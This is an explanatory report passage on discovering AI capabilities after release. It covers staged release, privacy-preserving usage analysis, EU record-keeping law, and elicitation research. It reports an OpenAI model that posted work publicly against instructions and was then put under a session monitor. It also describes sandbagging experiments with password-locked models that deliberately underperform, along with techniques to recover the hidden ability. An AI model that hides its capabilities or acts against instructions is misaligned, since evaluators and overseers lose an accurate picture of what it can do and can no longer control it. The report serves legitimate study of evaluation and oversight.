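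The essay also gives a reason to go slowly. Self-driving cars improved through repeated rounds of driving, collecting data and fixing faults, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let AI developers scale up experiments on people quickly. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported in February that the two had since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. They are also expanding the 2025 essay into a book, which they plan to publish in 2027, according to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

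### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer might give access first to its own staff, then to selected outsiders, then to paying customers, and finally to everyone. At each stage it watches what happens and fixes what problems it can before giving more people access. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview and then Fable 5 roughly followed this pattern. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Mythos-like AI model to the public* reports that Fable 5 went to business customers and paid subscribers, with safeguards that block some responses about hacking and biology.

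A small first group of users is easy to monitor, but it lacks much of the variety that helps users discover capabilities. An organisation using Mythos to repair its software has little reason to paste in a newspaper column and ask who wrote it. Safeguards also limit discovery later on, because ordinary users will not find out what the model would have done with a blocked request, although someone who gets past the safeguards might.

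Staged release also gives the people who get access first an advantage over everyone else. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while doing little to repair the weak infrastructure that makes AI-enabled attacks dangerous. That is a good reason to keep the early stages short and use them to fix that infrastructure.

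### Analysing conversations without reading them

Once millions of people are using a model, staff cannot read what they write, and most users would not want them to. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations without anyone reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
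2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into groups.
3. The software discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and summary for each of the others.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group that still contains private information.
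5. The software arranges the groups into broader categories, and staff explore them on a kind of map.

With Clio, staff do not have to decide beforehand what to look for. To test it, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put them in the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

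When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it keeps the small groups it normally discards, skips the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In this way it found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it then ran Clio to look for capabilities and harms that its tests had missed. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped staff refine safety measures and act against some accounts, but they do not mention finding a new capability.

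Clio is better at showing what people ask for than whether the model succeeds. If hundreds of people pasted in anonymous writing and asked who wrote it, Clio might well produce a group for that request. But the model that summarises the conversations usually cannot check who the real author was, so staff would have to run their own test to find out how often Claude was right. Clio also misses rare events. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

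The published results also leave out large parts of Claude's use. They cover individual users of Anthropic's free and Pro services, but not business accounts or people who use the model through the API, which lets other companies build it into their own software. Safety staff analyse some API traffic, but not that of certain trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from retaining their data. Businesses are likely to connect a model to private databases and unusual tools, so some of the most interesting discoveries may be happening in uses that Clio does not cover.

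Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a trial in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved people handing over consequential work, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

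The trial also showed that keeping the conversations private makes errors harder to catch. A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can read the originals to check. The teams practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude users' conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that this kind of analysis can still leak users' private information and offers no formal guarantee against it.

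### Reports from outside, and discoveries that stay private

Anyone who notices something strange can tell the developer or post it online. A useful report includes the exact prompt, the model version and the settings, so that someone else can repeat the test, as Piper's friend did on his own computer. Reports can come from users whom the developer's own analysis does not cover, including businesses and people running open-weight models. Vadlamani and colleagues note that users and outside researchers normally see only a system's inputs and outputs, while the developer's staff can examine the model and its training. People who report a capability can therefore show that it exists but can seldom explain it.

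Discovering capabilities in use depends on people being willing to report what they find. A criminal who finds that a model can break into a certain kind of system has good reason to keep quiet, and so does a company that has found a profitable use its competitors have missed. Other people may not realise that they have found anything new. Developers can also keep discoveries to themselves, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from publishing data about how people use their models. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI, and note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports and so includes only what journalists chose to cover. They favour protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report harmful events.

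A developer that runs its own service can still check its records to find some of the discoveries that users keep secret. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives, especially once there is an actual attack to compare the requests with. But by then the attacker has already used the discovery, so when a capability is valuable mainly to attackers, the developer may learn of it only after people have been harmed.

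### Pausing a model and rolling it back

Finding a problem early is useful mainly if the developer can act on it. After the failures it described in July 2026, OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows everything the model does in a session and can stop it. OpenAI then retested the model in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and continued monitoring.

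Even in this small trial, OpenAI could not undo everything the model had done. The model had posted some of its work on a public website against instructions, and although OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Pausing a model after public release also interrupts customers who have built products on it. Vadlamani and colleagues add that developers have to correct a released system too quickly to retrain it from scratch, so they need fixes they can apply to the existing model.

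How well a developer can watch a model and withdraw it depends largely on how people reach it.

| How people use the model | Can usage analysis see it? | Will others report discoveries? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat service | Yes, if many people do the same thing | Often, and in public | Yes |
| Business accounts and API | Partly, in safety investigations | Less often, because of confidentiality | Yes, at a cost to customers |
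| Accounts whose data the developer may not keep | Mostly not | Less often, because of confidentiality | Yes, at a cost to customers |
| Open-weight copies on other people's computers | No | Only if users choose to | No |

Open-weight models are in some ways the best for discovering capabilities after release, because any researcher can examine the model itself and train it further. But their developers can do the least about what researchers find, because they cannot recall the copies.

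## The case for keeping records and auditing on demand

A developer can record what a system is for, what data went into it and who is responsible, even if tests miss a capability and users never report it. Supporters of auditable records want regulators to rely on these records and inspect them when something goes wrong. European data-protection law has taken this approach for years. The EU first required organisations to declare in advance what they did with personal data, then replaced most of those declarations with records that each organisation keeps itself.

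### From notification to records

The EU's 1995 data-protection law, Directive 95/46/EC, required a controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, to notify a national authority before starting automated processing. Under Article 19, the notice had to give the controller's name and address, its purposes for processing the data, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any planned transfers outside the EU, and a general description of security. The authority entered most of this in a register that anyone could inspect. Member states could simplify or waive the notice where people faced little risk, or where the controller had its own data-protection official.

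The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in May 2018 and abolished general notification. Recital 89, one of the numbered paragraphs explaining the law, gives two reasons. Notification created administrative and financial burdens, and it "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". The recital calls for procedures that focus on processing likely to put people at high risk, especially processing that uses new technology.

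The internal record that Article 30 of the GDPR requires lists nearly the same items as the old notice, plus deadlines for deleting data. But the controller now keeps this list itself, shows it to the authority only on request, and does not have to publish it. The reform is therefore better evidence that it was wasteful to collect everyone's lists than that it was wasteful to write them. A drawback is that the public lost a register that anyone could search.

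In a hypothetical example, an authority with 1,000 hours of staff time and 10,000 notices a year can spend six minutes on each notice. If it instead opens only 50 records, in response to complaints or news reports, it can spend 20 hours on each. This works well only if the complaints and reports lead it to the records that most need checking.

### Article 30, field by field

A controller makes one entry for each "processing activity", a term the GDPR does not define. Thomas Helbing's guide *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)* recommends organising entries by business function, such as recruitment or sales, rather than by computer system, because one system often serves several purposes. A company that follows this advice may use the same language model in three departments and have no entry for the model itself.

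The table shows a completed entry for an imaginary French furniture shop whose website has a customer-service chatbot that runs on an American developer's model.

| What Article 30(1) requires | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| (a) Names and contact details of the controller and any joint controller, representative or data protection officer | The shop's registered name, postal address, telephone number and email address; the same details for its data protection officer |
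| (b) Purposes | Answering customers' questions about orders, deliveries and returns |
| (c) Categories of people and of data | Customers and website visitors: names, email addresses, order numbers, text of messages |
| (d) Categories of recipients | AI model provider, web-hosting company, parcel carriers |
| (e) Transfers outside the EU, if any | United States (AI model provider) |
| (f) Deadlines for deletion, where possible | Six months after the last message |
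| (g) General description of security, where possible | Encryption; access for customer-service staff only |

An entry must state the purposes of the processing clearly enough for an authority to make a first check of whether it is lawful, and riskier processing needs a more precise description. "External parties", for example, is too vague a description of the people whose data the company holds. A company that can open the data counts as a recipient even if it never does. The entry must also mark sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Helbing notes, however, that it need not contain everything the controller knows.

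None of the seven fields covers what the software can do. The shop's chatbot might be able to infer an illness from a complaint about a mattress, but as long as the shop never uses that ability, it can knowingly leave it out and the entry will still be complete and accurate. If the shop began using customers' writing style to catch fraudsters, it would have to record a new purpose. But the whole entry could stay the same even if the American developer replaced the model with a far more capable one.

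The fields cover what the controller intends. In Helbing's example, a badly configured permission exposes data to the wrong people. The controller does not add those people to its list of recipients, because the exposure is a personal data breach, for which the GDPR has separate rules.

The model's developer may know much more about the model than the shop does, but its record can be even shorter. If it handles the messages only on the shop's behalf, it is a processor, which lists its clients, the categories of processing it carries out for each, transfers outside the EU and its security measures. It does not have to list purposes or categories of data. According to Helbing, a provider of standardised cloud services may group similar work for many clients into one category, and may at first name only types of client, provided it can supply the full list on request.

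Lawmakers can add to what companies must record. Under the original text of the EU's AI Act, some providers that use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in a high-risk AI system must record why using those data was strictly necessary and why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not have worked. A similar rule could require a company to record which abilities it had tested for.

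### Impact assessments under Article 35

For processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, the GDPR requires more than a record. Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before the processing starts. It names three cases in particular:

- automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them;
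- large-scale processing of sensitive data or data about criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public.

In the assessment, the controller describes the processing and its purposes, checks whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned, and explains how it will address them. Article 36 keeps advance notification for cases where a high risk would remain despite these measures, by requiring the controller to consult the authority before going ahead. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law.

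The part on risks is the closest the GDPR comes to a list of abilities. A careful assessor at the furniture shop would consider what the chatbot might work out about customers, as well as what the shop wants from it. The assessor might think of illness and pregnancy, and perhaps even authorship. But the shop has to do an assessment only if it already expects a high risk, and a chatbot that answers delivery questions may not seem high-risk.

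Article 35 also requires the controller, where necessary, to review whether the processing follows its assessment, at least when the risk changes. Discovering a new ability while the system is in use can therefore prompt a review, if the controller hears of it. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish their assessments, so an outside researcher who finds a new ability usually cannot check whether the controller had already considered it.

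### A missing record does not make the processing unlawful

In May 2023, in case C-60/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a data controller's failure to keep a proper record makes its processing unlawful. An asylum seeker had challenged a decision by Germany's migration office, which sent its electronic file to a court in Wiesbaden. That court doubted whether the office had met its record-keeping duties and referred the question to the Court of Justice.

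The Court of Justice held that a breach of Article 30 does not by itself make the processing unlawful, so the person concerned cannot demand that the controller erase their data or restrict its use merely because the record is missing or incomplete. The controller still needs a legal basis for the processing, such as consent or a legal obligation, whether or not the record is complete.

The ruling prevents some absurd results. If every faulty record made the processing unlawful, a hospital might have to erase a patient's file because a clerk had left out a deletion deadline. The ruling also limits what a record can achieve, because a faulty one does not by itself give customers the right to have their data removed. An authority can still fine the company up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles,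 including the rule that processing must have a legal basis. The European Data Protection Board considered a separate question in a 2024 opinion, which was whether unlawful training affects whether the model can later be used lawfully.

A company that keeps no record may still have trouble if someone complains. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for showing that it has followed the regulation's basic principles, which is harder to do from memory.

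### Fewer companies may soon need a record

Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are already exempt from Article 30, but most of them fall under exceptions to that exemption. It does not apply if the processing poses a risk to people, is more than occasional, or includes sensitive data. Helbing points out that German employers must process data on their workers' religion to deduct church tax. As the law is worded, that alone requires almost every employer in Germany to keep a record, whatever its size.

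A package of EU amendments called Omnibus IV would make the exemption much wider. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later agreed on 1,000. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains the text they agreed in June. An organisation below the limit would need a record only for a specific activity that is likely to pose a high risk, or that is part of its core business and obliges it to appoint a data protection officer, such as regular, large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data. Employers would no longer automatically need a record when they use sensitive data to meet duties under employment law. The exemption would not cover public authorities.

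Under the agreed text of Article 30(5), whether a company qualifies depends only on its number of employees, so a very profitable AI company with 900 staff could qualify. Press reports can give the impression that a company must also pass a financial test. Paulic's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*, for example, describes the package in terms of a new category of company with fewer than 1,000 employees and limited turnover or assets.

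Parliament approved the package in late November 2026. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) reports that each of its four laws received between 572 and 627 votes, and Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) confirms that the vote covered the limit for records. As of 27 November, the Council still had to adopt the package formally, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The limit remains 250 until the Council does so and the new rules enter into force, 20 days after publication. The EU is also negotiating separate changes to the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the Council's position on those changes, which it settled in October.

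The new exemption would save a good deal of routine paperwork, such as entries for payroll, but it is less suited to AI. A chatbot company with 200 employees and millions of users must now keep a record, because its processing is clearly more than occasional. Under the new text, it would first have to decide whether the processing is likely to pose a high risk or whether its core business requires a data protection officer. Many chatbot companies would probably still need a record, because users tell chatbots about their health and beliefs. But a company that has not noticed what its model can infer about people may judge the risk to be low and keep no record, in one of the cases where an investigator would most want one.

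### Documentation under the AI Act

The AI Act treats general-purpose models similarly, defining them partly by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Article 53 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) or national authorities on request. As with Article 30, regulators do not have to collect a copy from every provider.

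The documentation is much more technical than a GDPR record. It must include the model's design, size, training process, training data and computing resources. But it begins with the tasks the provider intends the model to perform and the kinds of AI system it can go into. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations in detail, including the results and any adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. For those models, an investigator could at least learn what the provider looked for and what it found.

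The Act requires a provider to give companies that build on its model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. But the minimum information required also starts with the intended tasks, and the Act does not say how hard a provider must look for other abilities.

Providers of free and open-source models whose parameters are public do not have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. Outsiders can examine such a model themselves, which partly makes up for the exemption. But they cannot work out from the parameters alone what the developer meant the model to do or which tests the developer ran.

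Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. They mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in other products. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), two new bans took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The duty to document general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year when the amendments took effect.

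| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal record under Article 30 GDPR | Applies; the limit for the exemption is still 250 employees |
| Impact assessment under Article 35 GDPR | Applies to processing likely to pose a high risk |
| Documentation of general-purpose models under the AI Act | Has applied since 2 August 2025; providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
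| Documentation and other duties for high-risk AI systems | Will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Why records might work better than lists of abilities

The best argument for the third position is that it requires people to write down only what they can know. A company can have a complete record of its own decisions on the day of release. The furniture shop, for example, chose what its chatbot is for, which messages it keeps, who receives them and when to delete them. But neither the shop nor the model's developer chose everything the model can do, and nobody knows how to make a complete list of its abilities.

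A record written beforehand also gives an investigator something to compare with what happened. Suppose a customer complains that the shop started sending her advertisements for cots after she asked the chatbot about a delivery, and that she had told nobody she was pregnant. The investigator asks for the chatbot's entry, which lists answering questions about orders as its only purpose. The shop now has to explain whether it went beyond that purpose or failed to record a second one. If it could write the record after the complaint, it could add advertising and claim to have planned it all along. The entry also shows where else her messages went and whether the shop should have deleted them.

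Keeping records also adds little work for a company that already meets its other duties. Helbing notes that companies need most of the same information to tell people how their data is used and to answer requests for copies, for example. A company can also do this work before it knows whether anything will go wrong.

Most of the weaknesses come from the same features. The company writes its own record, and if no authority asks to see it, nobody outside the company may notice that it is wrong. Authorities often ask only after hearing about a problem, for example through the serious-incident reports that the AI Act requires, and by then someone may already have been harmed. Regulators can reduce these weaknesses by also inspecting some companies at random, which would give every company a reason to keep its record accurate.

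### When a model has no fixed purpose

All of this works for the furniture shop because the shop has few purposes. A company that trains a general-purpose model wants it to do whatever customers will find useful, including things nobody has thought of yet. The company could accurately record its purpose as "answering users' requests", but almost every use of the model would fit that description, so an investigator would have nothing useful to compare with what happened. A longer list of purposes would be more informative but would soon be incomplete.

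The GDPR is supposed to prevent such vagueness. Article 5 requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule, called purpose limitation, is much easier to apply to a mailing list than to a model that can write a poem, repair a program and identify an author.

One reply is to split the record-keeping. The developer would document how it built the model, and each company that used the model would record what it used it for. This is sensible, and roughly how the two EU laws work together. But it fails for consumer chatbots, because no company stands between the developer and the user to give the model a narrower purpose. Someone at home who pastes a neighbour's anonymous post into a chatbot out of curiosity has no duty to record anything, because the GDPR does not apply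 to purely personal activities. The chatbot company does keep a record, but it gives the purpose as answering requests, which covers this use too.

### Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's stricter rule

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose closing a gap in the law by applying purpose limits to AI models themselves. A company may collect personal data for one purpose, anonymise them and train a model on them. The GDPR may then no longer apply to the anonymised data or the model, so anyone who obtains the model can use it for another purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are especially worried about reuse in areas such as insurance and hiring, where a model could score customers' risks or screen applicants.

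They propose that whoever trains a model should have to define its purpose, and that the law should restrict its use to that purpose. A hospital could then train a model to detect depression in patients' speech, but an employer could not run it on recordings of job interviews, whether or not the model still contained any patient's personal data. No one would have to predict that an employer might want the model, because any use outside the stated purpose would already be unlawful.

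Limiting a model to its stated uses restricts unlisted capabilities without anyone having to find them. If a developer stated that its model was for programming and customer service, a company that discovered the model could also identify who wrote a text would have no right to sell that as a service. Under the record-keeping approach, the same company could add a new entry to its records and sell the service, as long as it had a legal basis and met the GDPR's other requirements.

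The rule would also forbid much that people value. Users could not have used GPT-3 to design websites unless OpenAI had thought to list web design among its purposes. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid general-purpose models altogether, because a purpose such as "any task a user may have" restricts nothing. If regulators accepted purposes that broad, the rule would have the same problem as the vague record. Publishing a model's parameters would also become difficult, because a developer cannot make people who download a copy keep to the listed purposes.

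The AI Act contains a milder version of the idea. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Once the delayed rules apply, an employer that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to meet the requirements for such tools, including documentation and risk management. This rule allows new uses but holds someone responsible for the dangerous ones, and it seems better for general-purpose models. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal is more convincing for narrow models trained on sensitive data, whose makers can state a purpose fairly easily and whose reuse could seriously harm people.

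Even the strict rule governs only what people may do with a model. If the law restricted a chatbot to customer service, the chatbot could still recognise a columnist's prose, and a stalker would be no more likely to obey that restriction than any other law.

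## How much testing before release can find

Supporters of listing and supporters of learning from use disagree first about how much a determined tester can find. Listing works only if tests catch the few dangerous capabilities reasonably often. Learning from use appeals most to people who think testers will miss a lot however hard they try.

A model that fails a test might still pass with another prompt or tool. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) calls a capability hidden from a tester if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the tester doesn't know which one. Telling the model to imitate a professional translator counts as a reasonable prompt, but pasting in a French–English dictionary doesn't, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability.

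### From a better prompt to further training

The easiest way to elicit more of a model's capabilities is to change the prompt. Small details can matter. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester can also write the first few words of the answer and let the model continue, which is called prefilling.

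Adding a few solved examples to the prompt usually works better, since they show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. The tester needs correct answers for these examples, which are easy to get for school mathematics and harder for a task nobody has tried before.

Tools and scaffolds can change the result much more. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study that put Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 33% on a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and at 62.2% with a lot. But building a good scaffold takes skilled work. When METR measured the length of tasks that various models could complete, it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less tuning for the others. Differences between models in such a study may partly reflect how much tuning each model's scaffold received.

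A tester can also let the model compute for longer before it answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tried this at the UK's AI Security Institute with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They raised the limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and let each model submit as many as 999 answers per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in only five of them did it learn whether each answer was right.

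| Test | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

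The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. Scores on the software tests may have risen little because the usual limits were already generous. But scores on the medical test also barely rose, even though its usual limit is very low, so a tester can't tell from the limit alone whether a score is too low.

Hacking is one of the capabilities developers most want to measure. The Institute had separately run ten models on 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally made better use of large limits, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A developer that keeps the same limit from one model to the next may therefore underestimate how much the new one has improved.

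These scores show what a model can produce, which may be more than a user could get from it. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. The difference matters less for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, than for a patient who can't tell which of five diagnoses is correct.

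Further training is often the strongest method, but the tester again can't tell from a rise in accuracy whether it drew out an existing ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) suggests measuring how much information, in bits, the training put into the model. This is the model's total prediction error on the training answers, each measured just before the model learns from it, minus the total error the finished model would make on the same amount of data. If a model becomes good at a task after absorbing very few bits, most of the ability was probably there already, and somebody with little money or data could have brought it out too.

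### Hiding an ability and trying to get it back

Testers can't tell how good their tests of an ordinary model are, because they don't know what the tests have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by testing for abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter programming model wrote code as badly as a model with 1 billion parameters when the prompt lacked the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

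The researchers used five kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For tasks that required a long answer, further training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because one letter carries much less information than a page of code. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, even some they had locked with a different password.

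Training on poor examples, taken from a weaker model, left performance below the level the password produced, however many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a score, recovered most of the performance if the model's first attempts were tolerable. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, training on the reference explanations never raised performance to the level the password produced. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that training on examples may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write them.

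*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial way around this problem. The model labels a set of examples itself. The method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. In one experiment, the model saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one by the man. The trained model was right 80% of the time, as often as a model trained on the true answers, while five human annotators averaged 60%.

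The model did no better than guessing with this method when Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun", because nothing in its idea of a good poem pointed to that rule. The method therefore doesn't need human answers, but it does need a person to name the task and a model that already has a suitable concept. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so people there were testing what a model could infer about a writer almost a year before Piper's discovery. Guessing a writer's gender is close to naming the writer, but they could not have predicted from a good score on the first task how well a later model would do the second.

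### Newer experiments with locked models

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways to elicit hidden abilities from two kinds of altered model. Some models had password locks, and others also had "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal processing on forbidden subjects so that it produces nonsense. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and further training could both recover hidden abilities, although only further training worked for writing code. Steering, which adds fixed amounts to the numbers inside the model as it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended further training wherever possible.

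Le and colleagues then showed that a different edit to the same internal numbers does work. Let *h* be the list of numbers at one layer of the model, and let *v*, a list of length one, be the direction in which *h* typically differs between honest answers and answers where the model holds back. Their edit replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*

where *t*\* is the usual value along *v* when the model answers honestly. Steering nudges the value along *v*, whereas this edit sets it. In one small model, the value was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved roughly 60% of the way between the two, then rose sharply. A push that stopped short of that point achieved very little, which explains why steering had failed.

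Across eleven password-locked models, the edit recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance, about as much as further training did. It also recovered 94% and 99% on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% on a third. It did not work on models with circuit breakers, which disrupted the processing again at later layers.

In a real test, the edit requires a few examples of the model answering honestly, but a tester who has never seen the suspected ability has no such examples. *Activation Flow* (2026) replaces them with 40 questions and their correct answers. Across six locked models, this raised average accuracy on four-choice science questions from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% after further training and 92% before the models were locked. The 5% starting score already revealed the hidden ability, since guessing would have scored about 25%. A model can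 score that far below chance only by identifying many of the correct answers and avoiding them.

The ranking of methods is less settled than these results suggest. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) compares several of them on two versions of the open-weight model Mistral. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Password, base version | Password, chat version | Circuit breaker, base version | Circuit breaker, chat version |
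|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Further training, small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Further training, all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The paper's own edit to the model's attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

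Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than further training on both password-locked models, although Greenblatt and colleagues had found further training very effective. Differences in the training data or settings may explain the discrepancy, and results also varied widely between repeated training runs. On the base version with a circuit breaker, further training scored about twice as high as the five examples. The paper's own edit came within six points of the best score in the table on all four models, but a tester who relied on any one of the other five methods would have badly underestimated at least one model. All four are versions of the same model, so it is still safer to try several methods and report the best result.

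These experiments suggest that when a dangerous capability is already on a developer's list, one of the methods has a fair chance of bringing it out, provided the model has the ability and the tester has some correct answers. They are much weaker evidence about unlisted capabilities, because in every experiment the researchers knew which ability was hidden and had questions ready to test for it. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers had added the locks themselves. Those locks may be easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model.

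### How closely academic researchers look

Academic researchers also test models, and their thousands of papers might fill gaps left by developers' testing. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how far such papers can be trusted as a guide to what AI can do. They used a language model to sort 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education.

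The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on an Epoch AI index that sets GPT-5 at 150, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. These figures depend heavily on estimated dates, because fewer than a fifth of the papers available in full included test dates. Among 746 papers that included a test date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

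Few papers properly described how they elicited the models' capabilities. Of the papers available in full that tested reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was turned on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a cheap model without tools and with reasoning turned off.

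Small handicaps can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine separate choices each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, and the effects are independent, only 39% remains. In practice the effects interact, and the audit did not repeat any of the tests, so nobody knows how many reported failures would become successes with a better model and better elicitation. The audit is a good reason to distrust a published claim that AI can't do something. Handicaps are less of a reason to doubt a published success, because the model managed the task despite them.

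### Having one model invent tests for another

The methods described above all start with a task that a person has chosen. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a model choose the tasks instead. A "scientist" model invents tests for a "subject" model, and the two can be copies of the same model.

The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round it looks at a random selection from the archive and proposes a new type of task, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It tries the task on the subject and adjusts the difficulty. The software then finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist decides whether the new one is different enough to be interesting. If so, the subject attempts the task several times. The task goes into the archive as a capability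 if the subject consistently succeeds, or as a weakness if it consistently fails.

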